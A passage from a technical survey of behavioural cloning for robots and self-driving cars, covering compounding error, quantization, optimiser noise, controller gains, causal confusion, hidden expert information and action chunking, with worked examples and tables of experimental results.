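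These are artificial policies, but some commonly used methods also break the conditions. A diffusion policy generates an action by refining random noise over several rounds, so the spread of its actions can differ from state to state. With action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) analyse the benefit of chunking in theory in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

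Simchowitz and colleagues tested both on a version of System A with a four-dimensional state and slightly weaker instability. Each policy trained on 8,192 demonstrations, and the rollouts lasted up to 32 steps. The expert keeps p at zero, so the researchers measured the largest value of p each policy reached. Plain cloning with squared error did badly, and its rollouts got worse during training even as its validation loss fell. Diffusion policies did better, and those with chunks of several actions did better still, with no exponential growth in error. Random actions gave larger errors at first but eventually outperformed all the learned policies, because the system is stable unless the actions steer it in a harmful direction.

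Robotics researchers usually justify diffusion policies by the need to represent several ways of doing a task. In this experiment the expert had only one action for each state, so something else must explain the diffusion policy's advantage. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the diffusion policy also had a different network and learning rate from the plain clone. It also used only one system of the pair, whereas the theorem concerns performance on both.

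### From the construction to a robot

The theorem shows that even the strongest form of incremental stability does not by itself make cloning safe. It doesn't show that a typical robot is like System A or B. In the construction, p is exactly zero in all the relevant demonstrations, whereas people's movements vary. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

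Foster and colleagues' experiments also support this, since the clone's regret did not grow with T in Walker2d, where actions are continuous. Exponential growth is therefore possible when actions are continuous, but it is not the usual result.

In real recordings, the expert's state often hardly varies in some directions, such as a careful driver's distance from the centre of the lane. The learner has very little data from which to learn how to respond in those directions, and a poor response barely affects the validation loss. Several practical choices affect how much harm a poor response does.

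### Rounding actions into bins

Many robot policies built on language-model architectures convert each continuous action into one of a finite set of symbols, a step called quantization. The learner can then match the expert's symbol exactly, and the theory for discrete actions applies to the symbols. But the robot carries out a rounded action, and more demonstrations do not remove the rounding error.

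In the one-number example, suppose the expert's action is rounded to the nearest hundredth, so each action is off by at most 0.005. Since the expert multiplies x by 0.7 at each step, x ends up no further from zero than 0.005/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.017, however long the task is. If the expert did not shrink x, the rounding errors could build up without limit.

Cao and Xie's analysis of learned policies instead requires the system itself to be stable, so that any run whose actions stay close to the expert's also stays close to the expert's path. The one-number system does not meet this condition, because of the factor 1.2. A policy is smooth if it gives each action nearly the same probability in two nearby states. For a stable system and smooth policies, a random expert's clone has a regret of at most about T√(log|Π|/n) + T²ε_q, where ε_q is the average rounding error. For the 600-step drive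 with ε_q = 0.004, the rounding term is 1,440, more than the maximum cost. Their lower bound has a rounding term of only Tε_q, or 2.4, and they reach it with a method that also learns a model of the dynamics. The method plans a whole rollout inside the model, then carries out the planned actions without looking at the real state.

Their analysis also gives a reason to prefer simple bins to a learned set of representative actions. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error in every state, whereas a learned set may have a small average error on the expert's states and large errors elsewhere. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which a learned set has an average error of order ε_q, yet the policy loses a fixed fraction of the total reward. The loss occurs even with unlimited data, because small rounding errors take the policy to states where the errors are large.

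They also derive a result that seems to contradict Simchowitz and colleagues. If the system is stable and the learner's policy is smooth in this probabilistic sense, the regret is at most about T times the summed action error, with no exponential factor. A deterministic policy can't meet the smoothness condition unless it always takes the same action, so the result doesn't apply to most policies trained by plain behavioural cloning. Adding noise to its actions could make a policy smooth enough, but if the expert is deterministic, that noise counts towards the action error and weakens the guarantee.

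### Noise from the optimiser

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each small random batch of examples. The random choice of batch makes the weights jitter. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that this jitter can greatly affect rollouts while hardly changing the training loss.

In one experiment, researchers made the cloning problem as easy as they could. The expert was a network trained to control Walker2d, and it always took the same action in a given state. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and a network able to represent the expert's policy. Its validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward of its rollouts swung sharply, sometimes from one update to the next. The researchers also took a network that did well and changed its weights by tiny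 amounts in two directions. The loss changed smoothly, but the reward jumped erratically.

The swings continued even when every update used new demonstrations, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularization did not remove them. Bigger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them but slowed training. Both of these changes reduce the jitter, which is good evidence that the jitter caused the swings.

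The cheapest remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. The program keeps a second copy of the network, θ̃, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ)θ̃ + γθ

The one-number example shows why averaging can work. Suppose the learner's coefficient keeps jumping between −0.1 and −0.9. The squared error is the same at both values, but x grows at one and shrinks at the other. Their average is −0.5, which is the expert's coefficient. Block and colleagues found that averaging reduced the swings in every set-up they tried and never hurt performance.

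The effect of the jitter depends on the task. The swings were milder for a simulated humanoid, and they were harmless in a separate check on a simulated quadcopter. Walking is harder because the feet make and break contact with the ground, and an expert that moves close to the point of falling leaves little margin for error.

### Controller gains

A robot arm's policy often outputs a target position, which a lower-level controller turns into motor forces. The controller has two settings, called gains. Stiffness determines how hard it pulls towards the target, and damping determines how strongly it resists motion. Engineers usually choose the gains to suit the task, with soft settings for contact and stiff ones for precision.

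In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested how the gains affect cloning. They recorded simulated demonstrations as motor forces, then calculated the target positions that would produce the same movement under each pair of gains. The policies therefore learned from nearly identical states with different action labels, whereas collecting separate demonstrations for each setting would have changed the states too. Across several tasks and robots, the policies succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping.

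Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, points out that these settings had higher validation loss, and develops a theory of why they still did better. If ξ is the error in the target position and e the resulting error in the robot's position, then near the expert's path

m ë = −αe − β ė + αξ

where m is the mass, α the stiffness, β the damping, and the dots mark rates of change. Stiffness multiplies the prediction error as well as the pull back to the path. If ξ is random noise of intensity σ², the position error settles at a variance of σ²α/(2β). Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping cuts this to a quarter. Even if the new settings made the actions harder to predict and doubled σ², the variance would still be half what it was.

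Seo's limit on the probability of failure depends on the product of the validation loss and the controller's amplification, so ranking two settings by validation loss alone can put them in the wrong order. The derivation assumes that prediction errors are independent across steps and average zero. It therefore explains how a soft, damped controller filters out random errors, but is much less informative about a policy that repeats the same mistake after drifting off course.

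The finding may matter for existing data. Bronars and colleagues compared commanded and actual positions in DROID and in several datasets from Open X-Embodiment, two large public collections of robot demonstrations. The robots followed their commands closely, which suggests stiff gains. People operated the robot no less efficiently with soft gains. For policies trained in simulation, combining high damping with high stiffness made transfer to a real robot worse.

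### Lower validation loss, worse rollouts

Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, explain more generally why validation loss can mislead. They show that, for a linear system with a linear policy, the validation loss weights the error in each direction of the state space by how much the expert's states vary in that direction, while the loss in a rollout weights it by how much the learner's states vary. An error in a direction where the expert's states hardly vary adds almost nothing to the validation loss, but feedback can make the learner's states vary widely there. They construct two policies, one of which has a much lower validation loss than the other but a much higher loss in rollouts.

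Ordinary gradient descent adds to the problem by learning slowly in those directions. If one input has a hundredth of the variance of another, the learner corrects errors in its response to that input about 100 times more slowly. DoPr compensates by multiplying each layer's gradient by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together, before passing the result to a standard optimiser such as Adam or Muon. The network then learns at a more even rate in all directions, including those that have little effect on the training loss.

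On a simulated humanoid, adding DoPr to each of four standard optimisers increased the final reward. On two difficult simulated robot tasks, hanging a tool on a frame and passing an object between two arms, DoPr raised the success rate with both Adam and Muon, although the training loss was no better and sometimes worse. All these policies already used weight averaging, so the gains were in addition to any from averaging. The robot task results come from three random seeds per method and use the best checkpoint from each training run, which a designer can find only by running rollouts.

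Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With Adam alone, higher learning rates lowered the loss on held-out solutions but reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With DoPr, lower loss generally went with higher accuracy. Compounding error may not be the cause of the drop under Adam, because the held-out solutions and the test problems came from different sets, and a model can improve on one set while getting worse on the other.

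## Failures caused by shortcuts or missing information

A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions well on held-out recordings and still fail in rollouts for reasons other than a lack of recovery examples. It may rely on a cue that works only while the expert is in control, or the expert may have used information that the learner doesn't receive. To someone watching the rollout, these failures can look just like compounding error, but they need different remedies.

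### The brake light

The best-known example is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, but most later papers call it causal confusion, after the 2019 paper's title.

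Training favours a policy that relies on the brake light because such a policy makes few errors in predicting the driver's actions. Suppose a 600-step drive contains five separate stretches of braking. A policy that repeats whatever the driver did at the previous step is wrong only at the ten steps where braking starts or stops, or 1.7 per cent of the drive. It scores better than a policy that responds to pedestrians but gets 3 per cent of the steps wrong. Once in control, however, the first policy starts the drive without braking and never brakes, because it repeats its own previous action.

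The policy's failure to brake for the first pedestrian is not compounding error, because the expert met the same situation and the policy had made no earlier mistake. But if the policy brakes when it shouldn't, the brake light comes on and makes it brake again. This is compounding error, because the first mistake changed the next input.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained policies on two versions of each task, using the same networks and demonstrations. One version included the previous action in the learner's input, shown as a small number on the screen in the Atari games, and the other left it out. All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong,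 the extra input lowered both the held-out loss and the reward.

De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4) and a lower distance score (145 versus 269). The number of collisions varied widely, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

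### Finding the real causes by trying them

Recordings alone often aren't enough to identify which inputs the expert used. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state. One input that the expert used shared 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, but only 0.02 bits after controlling for the past. For the irrelevant input, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03. A statistical test that controls for the past would therefore wrongly indicate that neither input mattered.

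De Haan and colleagues propose training a policy for every possible set of causes and then testing the policies. With n inputs, there are 2^n such sets, or eight for the three inputs in MountainCar. During training, the program picks a set at random, hides the other inputs and gives the network a list of the hidden ones, so that a single network learns a policy for every set. The program then drives with different sets, records the total reward of each run, and fits a linear model that gives each input a weight. Inputs that tend to reduce the reward get low weights, and the program tries the promising sets more often.

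This method recovered most of the lost performance in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs and identified the correct inputs. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. In two of the three games, the method matched a policy trained on compressed images without the added number. A second version asks the expert for labels in states where the candidate policies disagree most. It needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which required hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. However, this version did not work in the Atari games.

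The successful version needs a reward for each run, which behavioural cloning does not require. It also needs inputs in which causes are separate from irrelevant clues. Performance fell when the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs using a fixed rotation. All five tests used a clue that the researchers had added, so they are good evidence that the problem exists but weaker evidence that the remedy would work on a real car.

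### A stopped car that stays stopped

In the same year, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar failure without a planted clue. The policy drove in the CARLA driving simulator using a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. It sometimes stopped and never set off again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. At ten recorded steps a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 steps, and the driver stays still in all but the last. A policy that stays still whenever its speed is zero is therefore wrong in one of those 300 steps.

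The problem tended to get worse with more data. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 90.7 per cent of its routes and ran out of time on 4 per cent. One trained on 100 hours completed 55.3 per cent and ran out of time on 42 per cent. In the new town with familiar weather, however, timeouts on empty roads fell from 12.7 to 7.7 per cent. Results also varied considerably between random seeds, but averages over four training runs, for networks without pretrained weights, also showed more failures from inertia as the data grew.

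Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as free space or a traffic light, and to depend less on the speed input. With 10 hours of data, the added speed prediction raised the success rate on empty roads in the new town and weather from 66 to 90 per cent, though some cars still failed to restart.

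During about a fifth of the recording, the researchers disturbed the expert's steering and kept the corrections in the training data. These examples show how to return to the lane, but not how to start moving again after an unnecessary stop.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

The expert in CARLA was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. If an expert acts on information missing from the learner's inputs, no choice of loss or amount of data will produce a faithful copy.

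Suppose a parked van hides the pavement from the learner's camera. In one case in ten, a pedestrian is about to step out, and the expert knows this and brakes. The learner receives the same image in all ten cases, so it cannot respond to the pedestrian whichever loss it minimises. The policy that minimises logarithmic loss brakes with probability 0.1, the one that minimises squared error applies a tenth of the expert's brake pressure every time, and the one that minimises 0-1 error never brakes.

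In general, if x is the learner's input and z the hidden information, the best the learner can recover is the expert's average behaviour:

π(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) π_E(a | x, z)

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states that this average reproduces the expert's rollouts provided that nothing beyond the history available to the learner influences the expert's choice. Yu also shows that some newer robot policies, which predict a future image and then infer the action that leads to it, have the same target as plain cloning if they train on the same demonstrations. The intermediate prediction may make learning easier, but it can't add information that the learner's history lacks, such as the missing pedestrian.

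Hidden information also makes a learner more likely to rely on past actions. Once the expert has begun to brake beside the van, the previous action indicates that a pedestrian is there, so a learner that receives it can predict the remaining steps almost perfectly. In a rollout, the previous action is the learner's own and gives no information about pedestrians. If the learner brakes by chance, it will probably keep braking even though no pedestrian is there. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the brake-light example the same way, with the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

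One solution is to change the expert. *LEAD* (2025), a paper on driving from sensor data, limits a rule-based expert's access to things outside the learner's field of view and to unrealistically precise information. The expert may then drive less well, but the learner can observe the reasons for the expert's actions. This is easier with a program than with a person, who can't easily ignore what they know about a road.

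### Feedback and the three regimes

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the causal explanation. They point out that in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the learner's inputs included everything that influenced the expert's action. Ordinary cloning would therefore learn the correct rule if it had unlimited data covering every state and a network able to represent the expert's policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited policy class, made worse by feedback. The learner comes to rely on its previous action, which predicts the expert's next action very well in the recordings, but once the learner makes a mistake, that input misleads it at the next step.

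"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" divides imitation problems into three regimes, according to whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Limit on cloning's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero as ε does |
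| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often as the learner | The smaller of uTCε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | T²ε |

The middle limit follows from the recoverability bound, uTε_π, where ε_π is the learner's error rate on its own states. If no state is more than C times as common in the learner's rollouts as in the expert's, ε_π is at most Cε. For the 600-step drive with ε at one per cent, u = 5 and C = 3, the extra cost is at most 90, compared with the T²ε limit of 3,600. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems fall in this regime and show that a simulator can then replace further queries to the expert.

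Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did well on many standard benchmarks, which they place in the easy regime. Adding the previous action to the input made little difference in most of their seven tasks. In Walker2d, it lowered the average reward from 5,349 to 4,451, but rewards varied so much that the drop may be partly due to chance. These results support the view that a well-trained network can often cope with the extra input. The experiments didn't cover hidden information, and Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

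The two accounts partly agree, since de Haan and colleagues also say that the misleading clue causes harm when the learner's states differ from the expert's. They disagree about whether more data and a better network would be enough. Codevilla and colleagues found that ten times as much data made the car stop more often, which seems to count against Spencer and colleagues but is what one would expect in their hard regime. The expert had no reason to stop on a clear road, so the extra 90 hours would have added few examples of restarting there.

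### Recent tests on robots

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) ruled out a shortage of data as a cause by using programs that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way to generate new demonstrations throughout training. The learner therefore could not memorise a fixed set. Policies that also received the preceding 24 states had a lower loss and predicted the expert's actions better, but they could do worse in rollouts. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may be copying its recent movement, or that the longer input may give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar, but they do not choose between these explanations. The demonstrations stayed close to the expert's path, so even unlimited data did not provide the full coverage that Spencer and colleagues' argument requires. The scripted experts also followed plans that cannot be inferred from the current state,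 which is a separate difficulty for a policy without memory.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of an input more directly in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They kept a large robot policy fixed and trained a small network to correct its actions, using examples of an operator taking over. They tested the small network with the large policy's proposed action as an input, which is the obvious design, and without it. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials. Adding the small network lowered success to 40 per cent when it received the proposed action, but raised it to 95 per cent when it did not.

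The small network has to predict h − b, where b is the proposed action and h is the operator's. When b is one of its inputs, the network can subtract it exactly, which leaves it to predict h from the camera images. Guo and colleagues prove that this is the same learning problem as predicting h without the large policy, whatever the amount of data. By their analysis, the input does harm because it lets the small network discard the large policy's skill. The proof leaves out a penalty on large corrections that they used in training, so it does not fully describe their system. They call the failure causal confusion, but it involves no feedback from past actions.

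### Diagnosing a car that drifts off the road

Suppose the cloned car drifts off the right side of the road about a minute into each drive. Its inputs are a camera image and its previous steering direction. The table lists the likely causes and the results to expect from each.

| Cause | Error on new drives by the expert | Error on the learner's states, with expert labels | Effect of removing past actions from the input | Effect of adding similar demonstrations |
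|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training data | High | High | Small | Both errors fall |
| No examples of recovery | Low | High away from the lane centre | Small | Small |
| Copying past actions | Low | High where the steering should change | The car drives better, though error on the expert's drives may rise | Small, or harmful |
| Missing information | Levels off above zero | Also stays above zero | Does not restore the information | None after the error levels off |

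The expert's new drives must be on the same road and in the same conditions as the learner's. If the error is low on old recordings but high on the new drives, the likely cause is ordinary dataset shift.

Spencer and colleagues recommend using a learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself as a standard measure in imitation learning. Park and Levine showed the value of this measure by training policies on the same information but scaling the inputs differently. The policies had nearly the same training and validation errors, but their success rates differed greatly. Each policy's deviation from a new expert plan, made from the states the policy reached, tracked success better, although it also counted some acceptable alternatives as errors.

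A high error on the learner's states can come from either a lack of recoveries in the training data or a shortcut. To find out which, the designer can remove the last steering direction from the policy's inputs and retrain. If the error on the expert's drives rises from 1 to 2 per cent but the car now stays on the road, the policy had been relying on the shortcut. A quicker check is to keep the image fixed, change only the last steering direction and see whether the policy's choice changes to match.

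Removing an input can also give misleading results. Speed or a series of images may still reveal past actions, and the policy may have a legitimate need for the removed input. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input because without it the network could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed.

If the error on the expert's drives stays at 10 per cent even with a larger network and more data, the driver may have been using information the camera does not show, such as a bend beyond the next hill. Random variation in the driver's steering would also keep the error from falling. Giving the learner a map would distinguish between these explanations, because the error would fall only if the driver had been using knowledge of the road ahead.

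The car may also leave the road when both error rates are low but u is large. The designer then has to find the individual actions that caused the departures.

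## Executing several predicted actions before looking again

Most current robot policies predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before observing again. This is called action chunking. The context length is the number of recent observations the policy receives, the prediction length is the number of future actions it outputs, and the execution length, k, is the number of those actions it carries out before observing again. Suppose the car from the lane example makes ten decisions a second and has a context length of 2, a prediction length of 16 and an execution length of 8. Its policy takes in the last two images, predicts 1.6 seconds of steering, carries out the first 0.8 seconds open loop and discards the rest.

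Two systems from 2023, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy, made the practice popular. ACT generates a chunk of actions with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random code into a plausible sequence. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk. Many earlier policies also predicted several actions, but they usually carried out only the first.

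The drawback of executing several actions before looking again is slower reactions. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 16 metres on each chunk without using a new image. Control engineers generally avoid long stretches of open-loop control for this reason. Yet robot policies trained on human demonstrations usually do best at an intermediate execution length and worse when they observe before every action.

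A common explanation, that 75 decisions in a one-minute drive give errors fewer chances to compound than 600, is incomplete because each decision now fixes eight actions and the policy can get any of them wrong. Two more specific explanations have since emerged, that chunks keep the learner from destabilising the system and that they make up for the learner's lack of memory.

### Letting a stable system settle

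In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) consider systems with incremental stability, in which small errors fade if the actions are fixed in advance. A learner can still make such a system unstable by responding wrongly to a deviation. If the learner carries out a chunk of several predicted actions, the deviation has time to fade before the learner responds again.

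System A, one of the two systems Simchowitz and colleagues used for their exponential lower bound, shows how this works. System A's expert keeps the number p at zero. Suppose the learner in System A has wrongly adopted the rule of System B's expert, which multiplies p by 2.19 at each step.

Suppose the learner now predicts a chunk by simulating System B. In the simulation, the first action brings p to zero, so the later actions in the chunk do not respond to p. The real System A then settles by itself. Within a chunk, p rises to about three times its starting value and then shrinks. The table shows a rollout that starts with p = 0.01 and q = 0.

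| Execution length k | Factor on p over one chunk | p after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 4 × 10^30 |
| 8 | 2.99 | 5,200 |
| 16 | 1.87 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.93 | 0.0075 |
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.0007 |

The learner makes its harmful correction 96 times when k = 1 but only four times when k = 24. Predicting a chunk is not enough in this example, because the harmful action is the first in each chunk. A learner that predicts 32 actions but carries out only one repeats the harmful action at every step and gets the result in the top row.

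For the general result, let C and ρ be the stability constants, as before, and let L limit how fast the policy's action changes with the state. The real system must be stable without feedback, and the learned policy must stabilise the dynamics it implicitly assumes, which need not resemble the real ones. If two rollouts differ by d at the start of a chunk, Zhang and colleagues show that they differ at the end by at most

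(1 + L) C² k ρ^(k−1) d

The difference between the starting states shrinks at rate ρ in the real system. It also makes the policy predict two different action sequences, which converge at the same rate in the simulation. The factor k appears because each of the k actions can pass on some of the original difference. Since ρ^(k−1) eventually shrinks faster than k grows, a long enough chunk brings the rollouts together.

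With L = 1, C = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the bound falls below d at k = 7. Making (1 + L)C² ten times larger raises this only to k = 11, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the constants. Beyond a threshold of this kind, the theorem bounds the learner's trajectory error (the sum of squared differences between its rollout and the expert's) by a constant times the squared action error on the expert's states. The constant does not depend on T.

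Ordinary training does not ensure that a policy stabilises the dynamics it assumes. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments and only trained networks to output several actions. On a six-dimensional system related to System A, networks with chunk lengths from 1 to 16 all reached a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially when the policy observed at every step, and longer chunks reduced the growth.

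Chunking can do harm when the system is unstable without feedback. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, a deviation grows sixfold during a ten-step chunk before the policy can respond to it. Chunking also performed very badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without low-level controllers to stabilise it. Robot arms usually fit the theorem better, because most have such controllers.

### Tool hang with a memoryless expert

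Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on tool hang, a difficult simulated robot task from the Robomimic benchmark. To rule out the possibility that chunks help only because human experts rely on memory or hidden information, they trained a policy on the benchmark's demonstrations and used it as the expert for a new dataset. This expert received the full state and always took the same action in a given state. The new dataset included only its successful rollouts.

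They then trained learners with different prediction lengths on 100 of these rollouts and varied the execution length. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while prediction length had a smaller effect. The success rate fell again at long execution lengths, as expected when a robot acts for more than a second without new observations. Chunks also did better when they repeated the experiment with 50 rollouts.

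The experiment is good evidence that chunks can help even when the expert doesn't use memory. It does not establish that instability was the cause, because nobody measured whether the learned policies made the system unstable. It also used few demonstrations, which became the main point of dispute.

### Experts who remember

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that chunks mainly compensate for short contexts. An expert is non-Markovian if its actions depend on the past as well as the current state. People are non-Markovian because they pause to check a grip, count attempts and follow plans that no camera records. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two observations, partly because designers fear that a longer history would lead to causal confusion.

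Suppose an operator always waits ten steps before inserting a part, and nothing in the scene changes during the wait. A policy with a context length of 2 receives almost identical inputs throughout, so it cannot tell how long it has waited. If it moves with probability 0.1 at each step, it waits ten steps on average, but about 4 per cent of its waits last more than 30 steps. If it always picks the most common action, it never moves. A chunk that begins just before the pause can include all ten waiting steps and the movement that follows.

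Chunks also help with repeated movements. An operator may align a part, back off and align it again, and two demonstrations can together form a loop that neither contains alone. A policy that chooses a new action at every step can repeat such a loop until time runs out. If it instead executes chunks longer than the loop, it continues past the point where it would have chosen to repeat it.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a gear, and doing a series of kitchen chores. Their policies had a context length of 2 and a prediction length of 15. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate execution length k on every task. When a Markovian program supplied the demonstrations, success was highest at k = 1 and fell almost steadily as k increased.

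This comparison changes more than the expert's memory, because a program also varies its actions less than a person does. Variation alone can cause problems. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that choose at random among valid actions and may start round one side of an obstacle, then switch to the other. Executing actions in chunks would keep such a policy on one side for longer, even if the expert had no memory.

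The table-leg task provides a better-controlled test. Zeng and colleagues changed the Markovian program only by adding hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignments. With these additions, an intermediate execution length was again best. At low k, the robot often hovered or kept aligning the leg without picking it up or inserting it.

### More data and more corrections

If chunks help mainly by reducing compounding error, other remedies for compounding error should make chunks less necessary. Zeng and colleagues tried two on the table-leg task, the first of which was more data. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian program, the best execution length was 4, which supports Zhang and colleagues. The advantage of chunks disappeared at 200 demonstrations, and increasing the number to 1,000 barely changed the best execution length.

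The other remedy was HG-DAgger. In each of three rounds, a person marked the step where each failed rollout went wrong, and the scripted expert continued from there. Each round added 40 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues repeated the procedure for five execution lengths and both kinds of expert, which meant annotating 1,500 failures by hand.

The corrections shifted the preference slightly towards shorter execution with the Markovian expert, but not noticeably with the non-Markovian expert. They reduced missed insertions and screwing failures, but the robot still got stuck in pauses and repeated alignments. This result provides limited evidence because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses and repetitions as the demonstrations. Even if they taught a policy with two observations to recover from drift, they could not teach it when to stop waiting.

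On the gear task, Zeng and colleagues added a little noise to the Markovian program's actions, because perfect insertions would have produced a very narrow set of states that the learner could easily leave. Spreading out the demonstrations is itself a remedy for compounding error, so the gear result doesn't show that k = 1 would also be best with perfectly clean demonstrations.

### Giving the policy a longer memory

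If chunks help because the learner lacks memory, longer contexts should reduce the need for them. Zeng and colleagues trained policies for the table-leg task on 200 human demonstrations, with context lengths from 2 to 20. The best execution length was 6 with a context length of 2, but only 1 or 2 with a context length of 16 or 20. On the other three simulated tasks, a long enough context also made an execution length of 1 the best choice or close to it.

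The gain in peak performance was smaller. With 1,000 demonstrations from the non-Markovian program, the best long-context policies succeeded in 93.2 per cent of rollouts with an execution length k below 4, while the best short-context policy reached 90.6 per cent with k = 6. Each figure comes from 500 rollouts and is the best of many settings, so the gap could be due to chance. With 200 demonstrations from that program, long-context policies still did worse when k was below 4.

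They also tested two tasks on a real two-armed robot that chose ten actions a second. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill from a bottle into its cap within 30 seconds. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a plastic bag barely larger than the slip. The training sets contained 516 and 540 demonstrations, and each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Context length | Pill, k = 2 | Pill, k = 4 | Pill, k = 8 | Bag, k = 2 | Bag, k = 4 | Bag, k = 8 |
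|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

When the context grew from 2 to 8 observations, the best execution length fell from 8 actions to 2 on both tasks. This supports the idea that memory can replace chunks. The evidence that a longer context makes the robot more successful is weaker. At the best execution length for each context, the robot succeeded 18 times with the longer context and 15 with the shorter one on the pill task, and 17 and 16 times on the bag task.

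Quick reactions are useful in these tasks because the robot must stop tipping as soon as one pill falls. They also helped in simulation, where nothing moved unexpectedly by itself. On the table-leg task, policies with long execution lengths mostly failed by missing the socket or by continuing to screw while the table top slid away. Both kinds of failure became rare when the policy observed more often.

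A longer context also has drawbacks. When the context grew from 8 to 12 observations, success fell on both real tasks. Success also fell substantially with longer contexts in one version of the block-pushing task. Training for too long especially harmed long-context policies. On the pill task, using the last saved version of a network instead of an earlier one could cut success by up to 40 per cent. Zeng and colleagues also used a special network for several tasks, with one image encoder for the two latest frames and another for the whole context.

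### The conflict over tool hang

Zhang and colleagues' result on tool hang seems to contradict this account, because chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that there were few demonstrations, which increases compounding error. The second is that the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only its successes could make the recorded behaviour non-Markovian.

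The shortage of data is the more convincing explanation, since chunks also worked better with demonstrations from their own Markovian expert when there were only 100 of them. The low success rate is a doubtful explanation for this expert because it always took the same action in a given state. Discarding its failures therefore changed which states appeared in the data but not which action followed each state. Filtering could matter only if the recorded state was incomplete.

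### Acting on old observations

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, also from August 2026, supports parts of both accounts and adds another. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so any benefit it brings cannot come from making fewer decisions.

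On 90 tasks from Libero, a simulated benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task, observations from ten steps earlier predicted the person's action better than current ones. This suggests that people weren't responding only to the current state. When opening a drawer in one task, people paused after reaching the handle. Only around that pause did a policy using current observations predict their actions much worse than a policy using earlier ones.

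The table gives success rates in per cent with the best chunk length or delay for each task. The last column is for a policy that picks its delay at random at every step.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero, 90 tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
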